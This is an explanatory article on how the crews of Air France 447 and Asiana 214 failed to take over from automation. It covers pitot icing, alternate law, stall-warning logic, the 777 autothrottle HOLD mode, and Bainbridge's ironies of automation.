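# Air France 447 and Asiana 214: why two airline crews failed when they had to take over from automation

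## What airline pilots supervise and what taking over requires

Two passenger flights, Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana Airlines 214 in 2013, crashed after their crews had to take over a task from automation and did it badly. Researchers who study how people supervise machines often use the crashes as examples, partly because the pilots were qualified and the aircraft could still fly.

The Air France aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals very likely blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the two copilots flying it lost control of its flight path, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard, according to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012).

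The Asiana aircraft, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco in clear daylight on 6 July 2013. The crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the aircraft's speed, but it no longer was. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the aircraft got too low and too slow and struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died.

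### Three systems and two pilots

On both aircraft, an autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, altitude or path the pilots have chosen. An autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engine thrust, usually to hold a chosen speed. A flight director shows the pilots what pitch (nose up or down) and bank to fly, but does not control the aircraft. It draws bars on the attitude display, the artificial horizon in front of each pilot. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the calculated path.

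On the A330 the same pair of computers does all three jobs, and each computer needs valid air data, including airspeed, from at least two of three independent sources. If the sources disagree too much, the crew can lose the autopilot, the autothrust and the bars at the same time. According to the BEA, the bars reappear on their own once two sources agree again, but the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

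Each system works in a mode, a setting that determines what it controls and toward what target. An autopilot may hold an altitude in one mode and descend at a fixed rate in another. Pilots choose modes, but a mode can also change as a side effect of something else they do. They can check the active modes on the mode display, a strip of text above the attitude display. One 777 autothrottle mode, HOLD, is central to the Asiana accident. Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that in HOLD the motors that drive the thrust levers disengage from them, and the engines give whatever thrust the lever position calls for. The autothrottle is still on in this mode, but no automatic system is controlling the speed.

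The A330 has a further layer of automation. Its pilots fly with side-sticks that send electrical signals to flight-control computers, which calculate how far to move each control surface. In normal law, the usual setting, the computers also limit pitch, bank and the angle at which the wing meets the air, so that the aircraft stays out of a stall even if a pilot pulls hard. If the computers detect unreliable airspeed readings, they switch to alternate law. The stick still works, but the computers no longer prevent a stall, and the pilots get only a warning.

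Two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring, called the "pilot not flying" in the French report, checks that path and handles other tasks such as the radio and the flaps. The captain or a copilot can take either role. On flight 447 the captain had left for a rest break, and the copilot in the right seat was flying while the one in the left seat monitored. On flight 214 the pilot monitoring was an instructor supervising the pilot flying, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

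Air France's manuals required crews to check the mode display, but to treat their own monitoring of speed, altitude, heading and thrust as the only guarantee of the flight path. If an automatic system did something unexpected and the reason was not immediately clear, they were to disconnect it. The BEA found that in practice, crews in cruise generally do no more than "confident monitoring" and think mainly about navigation and fuel. Their confidence is understandable, because the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint government and industry working group, credited these same systems with a significant part in what was then the lowest accident rate ever.

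### Stall and glidepath

A wing's lift depends on the square of the airspeed and on a lift coefficient, which in turn depends on the angle of attack: the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Tilt the wing further into the air and the coefficient rises, up to a peak. Beyond the peak it falls, and the aircraft stalls. For level flight the BEA writes the balance as

m·g = K · Ps · Cl · M²

where m·g is the aircraft's weight, K a constant for the aircraft, Ps the pressure of the surrounding air, Cl the lift coefficient and M the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At 35,000 feet the pressure is only about a quarter of its value at sea level, so Cl · M² has to be about four times as large. That leaves less room for error. Flight 447 was cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, which in level flight is also roughly the angle of attack, and the stall warning that sounded continuously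 less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected began at about 6 degrees.

Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch. Pitch is the angle between the nose and the horizon, and a pilot can read it off the attitude display. Angle of attack also depends on the direction in which the aircraft is moving. In the last values on flight 447's recorder, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, an attitude that looks like a climb. But the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, and moving forward over the sea at 107 knots. Ignoring wind, the air was therefore meeting it from about 45 degrees below the horizon, and the angle of attack was around 60 degrees.

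Lowering the nose ends a stall because it turns the wing back toward the oncoming air. The angle of attack drops below the critical value, the wing regains lift, and the aircraft gains speed as it dives. Thrust can help, but it does not by itself reduce the angle. A stalled wing has very high drag, engines have little power to spare in thin air, and engines mounted under the wing tend to push the nose up when thrust rises. Nearly three minutes before flight 447 hit the sea, its engines were running close to full power while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall procedure of the time called for pilots to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust simultaneously, and they expected to lose very little height.

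Lowering the nose loses height, and a landing aircraft has none to spare. Airliners usually approach a runway along a glidepath, a straight line that slopes down at about 3 degrees, or roughly 320 feet for every nautical mile. Of the four lights beside the runway, two white and two red mean the aircraft is on the path, and four red mean it is well below. At flight 214's target speed of 137 knots, staying on the path meant descending at about 700 feet per minute with some engine power. If the engines are at idle and the pilot raises the nose to stop the aircraft sinking, the speed falls and the angle of attack increases. In the last seconds of flight 214's approach, the control column was fully back and the stick shaker, a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall, was active, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from its board meeting on the accident. The crew began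 a go-around, adding thrust to abandon the landing, when the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why supervisors struggle to take over is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The paper is mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator then has two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

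Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-judged actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent long enough monitoring may perform like a novice again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the system or from their own clumsy inputs. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

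Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often and don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act within seconds has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but it is then unclear who will notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

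An aircraft in flight, unlike many industrial plants, cannot simply be shut down, so after a failure a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Bainbridge argued that if the failure leaves only a few seconds, a reliable automatic system has to respond, because no person can. With slower failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they hardly need to think about them, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise. She also suspected that the systems of the day relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

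*Ironies of Automation* draws on studies of industrial operators and laboratory volunteers, and contains no measurements of airline crews taking over in an emergency. The half-hour limit on attention fits Air France 447's night cruise over the ocean, but is much less relevant to the last minute of Asiana 214's approach, when speed and height were changing quickly. The argument about skill could apply to both flights. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar argument about the remedies. It says that training, procedures and design tend to treat variation in how people act as a defect, although few of them would work without that variation.

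### Being out of the loop

People who have been supervising automation instead of doing the task themselves are worse at detecting problems, understanding them and controlling the system. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) wrote in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that such people may notice a failure late or not at all, and may struggle to decide whether to step in and what to do.

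The most familiar of the several components proposed in the literature is lapsed monitoring, which has more than one cause. Alertness declines over a long watch, and even alert people look less at a system that has never failed them. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) found in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* that eye movements could partly distinguish the two causes, though they describe the whole problem as still difficult to quantify or predict after decades of work.

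Another component is a poor picture of the situation. Psychologists call this picture situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A pilot may see that the speed is falling and still not realize that it will keep falling. Decayed skill is also a component, much as Bainbridge described it. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* also lists reduced motor ability among the effects of moving from operating to supervising.

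It is less clear whether wrong beliefs about the system count as part of the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides from SA Technologies dated 2000 list problems in understanding the automation, such as poor mental models of complex systems, separately from it. In the Asiana case, a pilot who never learned that HOLD leaves the speed uncontrolled would still be wrong about it after ten minutes of hand flying, so supervising the automation did not create that error, though it may have made the consequences harder to spot. Flight 214 is a textbook case of the out-of-the-loop problem if the definition includes such errors, but only partly a case of it otherwise.

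### Announced and unannounced takeovers

A takeover is the moment when a person must control something that automation was controlling, whether or not the person has been alerted. The two crews differed sharply in how much warning they had.

| System | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot | Disconnected itself, with an alarm | Pilot flying switched it off |
| Autothrottle | Disconnected itself, with a warning | Stayed on in HOLD, not controlling speed |
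| Flight director | Bars disappeared | Off for the pilot flying, on for the pilot monitoring |

On the A330, an automatic disconnection of the autopilot triggers a red warning message and a sound pilots call the "cavalry charge". The loss of autothrust triggers an amber message, and a chime repeats every five seconds while the thrust stays locked at its last value. Flight 447's pilot flying immediately said "I have the controls", and 11 seconds after the disconnection the pilot monitoring said that they had lost the speeds, according to the BEA's transcript. The crew therefore knew they were flying by hand, but they still had to work out what had failed and what to do about it while controlling an aircraft at high altitude without its usual protections.

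Nothing failed on the 777, and the automation "worked exactly as designed", according to Cox. The pilot flying switched off the autopilot deliberately, so he knew that he had to control pitch and bank. When he moved the thrust levers to idle, he also became responsible for the speed, but he did not know this. The mode display indicated it directly with the word HOLD in green, which none of the three pilots registered. The other clues were the position of the levers, the engine readings and the falling airspeed. After the speed dropped below its target, 28 seconds passed before anyone added thrust.

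The two crews needed different help. A loud alert when the 777's autothrottle stopped holding speed might have given the Asiana pilots most of what they lacked. The Air France pilots were alerted within a second or so, and it is much less obvious what another alert would have added. The contrast is imperfect, because the Asiana crew knew about one half of their takeover, and the A330's flight director bars can return without a pilot requesting them.

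## Air France 447: from lost airspeed to a stall

The recorders from flight 447 lay under 3,900 metres of water for 23 months before a recovery team raised them in May 2011. They held about 1,300 flight parameters and two hours of cockpit sound, from which the BEA reconstructed the last four minutes and 23 seconds. They had recorded the speeds shown on the left-hand display and the standby instrument, but not the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying. The investigators could only partly work out what speed he saw, mainly from data left in the memories of the flight-guidance computers.

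At 02:10 UTC, nothing was wrong with the aircraft. According to *FDR Chronology*, a table of values from the flight data recorder, it was at 35,044 feet with an indicated airspeed of 282 knots, or Mach 0.82, and weighed 205 tonnes. The outside air was −38.8°C, about 15 degrees warmer than standard for that altitude. Because warm air is thinner, this lowered the recommended maximum altitude to about 37,400 feet. The limit bothered the pilot flying, who had wanted to climb above the cloud layer. At 02:08, the crew had turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and had begun slowing to Mach 0.8 for turbulence.

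### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner works out its speed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a heated tube that points forward, catches the oncoming air and measures the total pressure (Pt), which rises with speed. Other sensors measure the static pressure (Ps) of the surrounding air. The standard relation between the two and the Mach number M is

Pt / Ps = (1 + 0.2 · M²)^3.5

At Mach 0.8, the pressure in an unblocked tube is about 1.52 times the static pressure. If a blockage lowers this ratio to 1.06, the computer calculates Mach 0.3, although the aircraft has not slowed.

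Ice crystals can block a pitot probe without leaving any ice on the outside. They bounce off the nose of the probe and the cold surfaces around it, but some enter the tube, where the heater melts them and the water leaves through drain holes. When crystals arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they build up inside the tube, and the measured total pressure falls toward the static pressure. Once the cloud thins, the heater clears the blockage and the reading recovers, usually within a minute or two.

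The BEA calculated how such a blockage would affect the readings on an A330 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8. If the measured Mach number dropped to 0.3, the indicated airspeed would fall from 272 to 97 knots. The displayed altitude would also drop by about 300 feet, because the computers correct the static pressure by an amount that depends on the Mach number. A pilot would see both drops on the display even though the aircraft had not slowed down or descended.

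The A330 has three Pitot probes feeding three independent systems. This protects well against a broken heater or a faulty computer, but much less against icing, because all three probes fly through the same cloud. The European certification rules for probes covered icing by supercooled water, droplets that are still liquid below freezing. From 1995, Airbus added tests with ice crystals, which it assumed were one millimetre across, so the probes on flight 447 met a stricter standard than the law required. But nobody knew precisely what clouds above 30,000 feet contain, and no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet there. After earlier cases of lost airspeed, Air France had begun fitting a newer probe model, and it modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

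### Why the computers handed over control

The probe on the first officer's side began to ice up between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05. The captain's probe followed almost at once, and its reading dipped for less than a second. That dip disconnected the autopilot and changed the flight-control law for the rest of the flight. The standby probe failed at 2:10:07, and within about a second the autothrust had also disconnected and the flight director bars had disappeared.

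Two separate checks disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to alternate law. The flight-guidance computers need two air-data sources that agree, and they rejected two of the three, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds, which protects them against a single bad probe, but when two probes fail together, the middle value falls too. If it falls by more than 30 knots in one second, these computers switch to alternate law. Airbus designed this check to catch several probes icing up together. The computers had therefore detected the right kind of fault, but the crew received no failure message identifying it.

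The autopilot's disconnection is hard to fault. An autopilot using a false low speed could move the control surfaces in ways that did not suit the aircraft's real speed. Two matching readings do not guarantee a correct speed, since in earlier incidents two probes had sometimes given the same wrong reading.

The flight controls switched to a version of alternate law called 2B. In pitch, the stick worked almost as before. The pilot used it to command a load factor, measured in g, and the computers moved the tail surfaces to produce it. In roll, the stick now moved the wing surfaces directly, so the aircraft responded differently and no longer countered gusts automatically. The limits on angle of attack and on high and low speed were gone, as were the marks showing those limits on the speed scale. The limit on load factor remained.

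Alternate law 2B also lacks a warning that pilots get in most conventional aircraft, where they must pull steadily harder to hold height as the aircraft slows. If the thrust is too low to maintain speed, an A330 in this law can slow all the way to a stall without anyone touching the stick. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the pilot flying not recognising the approaching stall.

### Forty-six seconds to the stall warning

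A gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right in the first two seconds. The pilot flying moved the stick left to level the wings and also pulled it back, abruptly and much too far, which the investigators attribute partly to startle. His display also falsely showed a loss of 300 feet, which may have prompted him to regain height. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft began to climb steeply while he moved the stick from side to side, nearly to its stops, trying to control the roll.

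The pilot did not need to pull back on the stick at all. The BEA simulated the flight up to 2:10:54 without his inputs and found that the aircraft would have banked gradually, with little change in pitch or altitude. The investigators could explain his first pull fairly easily, but not why he kept pulling. They looked for a physical reason, but his seat was in a suitable position for someone of his build, and when he tested the controls before take-off, he had not pulled the stick back while moving it sideways.

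The crew had a memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed. At cruise altitude, it required them to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and hold the nose about 5 degrees up at a set thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe without any speed reading. The pilot monitoring said at 2:10:16 that they had lost the speeds, but neither pilot called for the procedure. Thrust was also too low for level flight, which needed about 95 percent on the engine gauge. It had locked at 84 percent because the autothrust had just been slowing the aircraft. By the time the pilot flying raised it, at 2:10:23, the aircraft was already climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, and its climb rate peaked at about 7,000.

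The pilot monitoring then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying pushed the nose down, but not far enough to start a descent. By 2:10:49 the nose was just over 6 degrees up and the climb had slowed to about 700 feet per minute. The aircraft was slow and high but had not yet stalled. Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back again.

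| Time since disconnection | Altitude | Pitch | Angle of attack | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 35,000 ft | about 2° | about 3° | Autopilot disconnects |
| 44 s | 37,500 ft | just over 6° | just under 5° | Climb has nearly stopped |
| 46 s | 37,500 ft | 7° | about 6° | Continuous stall warning begins |
| Just over 1 min | 38,000 ft | 16° | 16° | Highest point |
| 1 min 40 s | 35,000 ft | up to 15° | over 40° | Stall warning stops |
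| 4 min 23 s | Sea level | 16° | about 60° | Recording ends |

The false speeds lasted a much shorter time than the emergency. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right-hand display for at most 61. The pilot monitoring had prolonged the right-hand error by switching that display to the standby source, apparently to give his colleague a good reading, just before the original source recovered. The standby probe was still blocked. When it cleared, about a minute after the disconnection, all three displays correctly showed 185 knots, which was far too low.

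### Trading speed for height

The aircraft could not have climbed at 7,000 feet per minute on engine power alone. When the climb began, it was within about 2,400 feet of its recommended maximum altitude, a height it can reach while still climbing at 300 feet per minute or more on full climb thrust. It gained nearly all the extra height by losing speed.

Ignoring drag and thrust, the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant, and the mass cancels out:

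½ · v₁² + g · h₁ = ½ · v₂² + g · h₂

A jet cruising at this height moves through the air at about 240 metres per second. If it climbs 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, its new speed is

v₂ = √(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 199 m/s

That is a loss of about 17 percent. The recorded airspeed fell 33 percent, from about 275 knots to 185, and the difference has two causes.

An airspeed indicator responds to the pressure of the incoming air, which depends on density as well as speed, so its reading can differ from the aircraft's true speed through the air. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an indicated airspeed of 272 knots corresponds to a true airspeed of about 461 knots. If an aircraft climbs into thinner air at a constant true airspeed, the indicated airspeed falls.

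Standard-atmosphere values give a rough breakdown of the speed loss in this example. Slowing from 240 to 199 metres per second would take the indicated speed from 275 to about 225 knots if the aircraft stayed at 35,000 feet. The thinner air at 38,000 feet lowers it to about 210. The remaining 25 knots were lost because thrust was too low at first and drag rose steeply as the angle of attack increased, effects that the simple calculation leaves out.

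The lower, indicated speed is the one that matters for lift, because both depend on the pressure of the incoming air. By the top of the climb that pressure had fallen by more than half, so holding the aircraft up would have taken more than twice the lift coefficient needed in cruise, which the wing could not produce. The aircraft had climbed past the height its engines could sustain and, a few seconds later, the height its wing could sustain at that speed, and only momentum kept it rising. Drag was too high for full thrust to restore the speed. According to the BEA, from soon after the warning began, the crew could recover only by pushing the nose down and descending.

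### The fall

The aircraft started to shake about two seconds after the continuous warning began. This was probably buffet, the vibration caused by disturbed airflow over the wing. Airbus later flew tests in similar conditions, and its test pilots judged that at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, the buffet was strong enough to deter a pilot from increasing it further. Flight 447 reached that angle six seconds after the warning began.

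Meanwhile, the tail was moving into a position that made recovery harder. The A330's entire horizontal tail surface tilts to take over the steady part of the pilot's stick input, and this trimming stays automatic in alternate law 2B. As the pilot flying kept commanding nose-up, the surface moved from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 in about a minute, close to its limit, and stayed there until the end of the flight. Letting go of the stick would no longer have brought the nose down. Investigators fed the pilots' recorded inputs into a simulation of the flight-control computers, and it reproduced the tail's movements, so the controls had done what the inputs commanded.

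At 2:11:37 the pilot monitoring took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately. The captain returned from his rest break about five seconds later. By then the aircraft was back at roughly the altitude it had been at when he left, but it was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute and rolling to the right by up to 40 degrees. For about 30 seconds the pilot flying held the stick fully left and back. Soon after 2:12, with the thrust levers at idle, he said that he had no more displays. He then pushed the nose down and the angle of attack decreased, but every valid reading for the rest of the flight was at least 35 degrees.

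At 2:12, as the aircraft passed 31,500 feet, its angle of attack averaged about 40 degrees. The BEA judged that by then only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. No airline pilot had practised such a recovery, because simulators of the time did not reproduce a fully developed stall.

### How the stall warning worked

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice that calls "Stall, stall", followed by a cricket-like chirp and a red light. Three vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and the warning starts when the highest valid reading passes a threshold.

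The threshold falls as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. At Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle, so a moderate gust can raise the angle enough to reach it. Below about Mach 0.3 the threshold is much higher, at around 10 degrees.

This dependence on Mach number probably explains the warning's confusing start. The crew heard it for about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. Based on the actual angle of attack, it should have continued until about 2:10:15 and started again two seconds later. But with all three probes iced up, the computers calculated a very low Mach number, which raised the warning threshold to about 10 degrees and silenced it.

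The continuous warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. It stopped because of a different rule, under which the computers treat a system's angle of attack as invalid if that system's measured speed is below 60 knots. The vanes need enough airflow to give a reliable angle. If the values from all three systems are invalid, there is no warning. The rule exists mainly to prevent false alarms, and its designers presumably did not expect an airliner in flight to measure less than 60 knots. This can happen in a deep stall, because when the air comes from more than 40 degrees below the nose, the forward-facing probes no longer catch it properly and read far less than the true speed.

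The warning therefore stopped when the stall got worse and returned when it eased slightly. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down at about 2:12:17, the air met the probes at a less extreme angle, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, and at least one angle of attack reading became valid again. That angle was still far above the threshold, so the warning sounded. Pulling back increased the angle and lowered the measured speed, which stopped the warning. A pilot who did not know about the rule could therefore mistake pulling back for the correct response.

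The warning started again ten times after 2:11:45. At least twice, at 2:12:52 and 2:13:52, the recorder shows that the pilot flying was pulling back as it sounded. These inputs are consistent with the warning's logic having misled him, but they don't prove it, because he had been pulling back for much of the flight. The 60-knot rule also can't explain why the crew entered the stall, because the warning was continuous and correct during the first 54 seconds, while the angle of attack rose from about 6 degrees to more than 40.

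### Why nobody mentioned the stall

None of the three pilots mentioned the warning or the shaking. Any explanation for their silence is an inference, because the recorders captured only what the pilots said and did. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary gives only two possible explanations, that the crew thought the warnings were false or that they took the shaking as a sign of flying too fast. The BEA gives a longer list and also says the two copilots may never have recognized the warning as a stall warning.

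The main evidence for that possibility is the noise in the cockpit. The climb had taken the aircraft away from its selected altitude, which set off a separate alert, a chord that the pilots could have cancelled. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. At 2:10:47 one of them pressed a lit amber button, perhaps by reflex or to stop the noise. The button that would have silenced the chord was right beside it, unlit. Flying on instruments is mostly a visual task, and laboratory studies cited by the investigators suggest that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice even a loud sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see.

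Very little on the displays would have confirmed the warning. The A330 has no angle-of-attack gauge for its pilots. In alternate law, a red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the speed at which the aircraft nears a stall, but the computers had rejected the speeds needed to calculate it. The red light that accompanies the spoken warning also comes on in many other emergencies. Meanwhile, the flight director bars were indicating that the nose should be slightly higher.

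The crew may also have heard the warning and dismissed it. It sounded briefly twice at the start, and they could easily have thought it was false, as pilots in similar incidents had. The pilot flying may not have realized that the computers would no longer prevent a stall. His colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but as one of several messages he read in a hurry.

Most of the evidence for confusion with overspeed comes from the pilot flying. He reduced thrust four seconds before the continuous warning began. Fifty-one seconds after it began, he said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust levers to idle and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. He had reasons to fear high speed. In cruise, the upper speed limit is only about 10 knots above the current speed, and the lower limit is about 30 knots below it. Pilots learned in theory classes that buffet can mean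 either a stall or too much speed, although on the A330 only a stall produces it. An arrow on the speed scale, which predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, may also have misled him. When an iced probe clears, the speed reading jumps up, and the arrow can briefly show this as a strong acceleration. The investigators calculated that this probably happened around the time the stall warning started.

However, when the continuous stall warning began, he selected full thrust, which makes no sense in an overspeed but was half of the stall procedure. He then asked his colleague to confirm that he had done so. The stall-warning procedure for take-off also specified a pitch of 12.5 degrees, close to what the flight director was suggesting, and he may have remembered that number and applied it at 38,000 feet. If so, he did respond to the warning, but with a technique that works near the ground, where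 engines have power to spare. The BEA concluded that he mixed responses to two opposite dangers, pulling up and reducing thrust as if for an overspeed and adding thrust as if for a stall.

The captain had the least time to make sense of the stall warning. He would have heard it as he approached the cockpit, and he must have felt the shaking, but the warning stopped three seconds after he came in. After that it sounded intermittently, mixed with the altitude alert and the voices of his two colleagues, who told him they had lost control and had tried everything.

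## Asiana 214: from a mode selection to the seawall

Flight 214's instruments worked throughout its approach to San Francisco, and no low-speed alert sounded until 11 seconds before impact. The cockpit voice recorder survived undamaged. *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013) transcribes the recording for the NTSB and matches it to the flight data to within 0.2 seconds. *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright) reproduces much of the history and analysis that investigators drew from the recordings.

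The pilot flying was a captain converting from the Airbus A320. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had flown 33.5 hours in the 777 with instructors, and that every approach on those flights had used an instrument landing system. This system has two radio beams, a localizer that guides the aircraft to the runway's centreline and a glideslope that guides it down the glidepath. The glideslope at San Francisco was out of service that day, so the crew could use the localizer for direction but had to plan the descent themselves. The pilot flying intended to use vertical speed mode, in which a pilot sets a rate of descent and the autopilot holds it.

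The crew could also have used the vertical path to the runway that the aircraft calculated. The navigation display showed how far the aircraft was above or below this path. They could even have had the autopilot follow it, as NTSB investigator Roger Cox pointed out in a talk covered by Rosenkrans (2015) in *Lasting Impact*.

### Too high at five miles

At 14.1 nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was at 4,800 feet, slightly above a 3-degree path. The autopilot was in flight level change mode. In this mode, the crew select an altitude and a speed, the autothrottle sets the thrust to climb or descend to that altitude, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In a descent, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers back to idle and then changes to HOLD.

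HOLD was therefore a normal sight. Less than four minutes earlier, the pilot monitoring had read it off the display and the pilot flying had acknowledged it. It was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling speed through pitch.

A controller then told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until five miles from the airport. When the pilot flying selected 180 knots, the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft, and the rate of descent dropped from about 900 feet per minute to 300. Speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, would have let the aircraft slow and descend at the same time, but the crew did not use them.

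About 40 seconds after the controller's instruction, the pilot flying changed to vertical speed mode and selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute. As a side effect, this moved the autothrottle from HOLD to speed mode, which restored automatic control of speed by thrust. But the selected rate was slightly too low for a 3-degree path. An indicated 185 knots at 4,000 feet is about 195 knots through the air, which requires a descent of about 1,040 feet per minute, ignoring wind. The aircraft was already high, so it could not get back to the path at the selected rate.

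The crew lowered the landing gear 8.5 miles out, and the pilot monitoring said in Korean, "this seems a little high". The investigators put the aircraft about 900 feet above the path at that point, although the distance and altitude they give imply about 700. The pilot flying increased the descent rate to 1,500 feet per minute, which began to correct the error. Twenty-seven seconds later the crew set it back to 1,000, while the aircraft was still more than 500 feet too high.

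The crew passed the five-mile point at 2,085 feet instead of about 1,650, flying at 174 knots. They had to lose the extra height and slow to landing speed at the same time. Test pilots from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later tried this in a simulator. They found it difficult to settle the aircraft on a steady approach by 500 feet, and they could not do it without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. When they started from the correct height at the same speed, they succeeded consistently.

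### The unwanted climb

Shortly before the five-mile point, the pilot flying had set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the go-around altitude, as normal preparation. About 40 seconds later, as the aircraft descended through roughly 1,550 feet, the flight data recorder logged a change from vertical speed mode to flight level change.

The pilot flying told investigators that he had considered pressing the flight level change button to descend faster but could not remember whether he did. Investigators concluded that he had pressed it. The mode had given him an idle descent earlier, when the selected altitude was below the aircraft. Now the selected altitude was 3,000 feet, about 1,450 feet above the aircraft, so the nose came up and the thrust levers moved forward for a climb. Rosenkrans reports that William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, said the pilot had apparently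 forgotten about the 3,000-foot setting.

The pilot flying did not announce the mode change, and the pilot monitoring was busy with the flaps. The pilot flying had asked for flaps 30, the landing setting, while the aircraft was still four knots above the limit for it, so the pilot monitoring was waiting for the speed to fall. Three seconds after the mode change, the pilot monitoring moved the flap lever and the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot. The pilot flying then pulled the thrust levers back and lowered the nose. The levers reached idle 77 seconds before impact, and the autothrottle changed to HOLD.

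These two actions stopped the climb but removed both automatic means of controlling speed. The autopilot, which controls speed in flight level change mode, was off, and the autothrottle was in HOLD.

A green box surrounded the word HOLD on the mode display for ten seconds. During that time, according to Gregor's transcript, the pilots exchanged five short callouts about the flight directors and the speed. They also selected a new target of 137 knots, but nobody called out HOLD.

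### HOLD and the wake-up feature

The 777 can control its speed with either pitch or thrust, depending on the active modes. The autothrottle controls speed only in speed mode, shown as SPD. In flight level change, it starts in thrust mode, shown as THR, and can then change to HOLD.

| Autothrottle function | When it starts | What the thrust levers do | What controls speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
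| SPD | Crew select vertical speed mode, or the autopilot and both flight directors are off | Move to keep the selected speed | Autothrottle |
| THR | Crew select flight level change | Move to produce a climb or descent to the selected altitude | Pitch, through the autopilot or a pilot following the flight director |
| HOLD | In flight level change, the levers reach idle in a descent or a pilot overrides them | Stay where the pilot leaves them | Pitch, as in THR; on flight 214, nobody was using it to keep the target speed |
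| Wake-up | Speed stays below a minimum for one second, but not in HOLD | Move forward to restore the selected speed | Autothrottle |

Cox explains that Boeing created HOLD so that a pilot could adjust the thrust by hand without disconnecting the autothrottle. The mode ends if the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, which Flight 214 could not do because it was descending away from 3,000 feet. A pilot can also end it by choosing another mode, and selecting vertical speed again would have restored automatic speed control, as it had about eight miles earlier. The pilot flying saw no reason to do this, because he believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed once he let go of the levers.

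The wake-up feature, a safeguard against low speed, has a threshold of eight knots below the reference landing speed with flaps 30, according to Cox. The reference speed on this approach was 132 knots, so the threshold was 124. The aircraft reached that speed about 21 seconds before impact, at roughly 250 feet, based on interpolation between the recorded values. After the required one-second delay, the levers would have started forward with about 20 seconds left. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time, recalls in an article for Informa Markets that the agency reached the same figure and found that the extra power might have prevented the accident.

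The feature did not activate because the aircraft was still in flight level change, with the autothrottle in HOLD. *FLCH*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a note that rules out automatic activation in that mode and below 100 feet on approach. The 100-foot restriction would not have prevented activation, because the aircraft was well above that height when its speed fell below the threshold.

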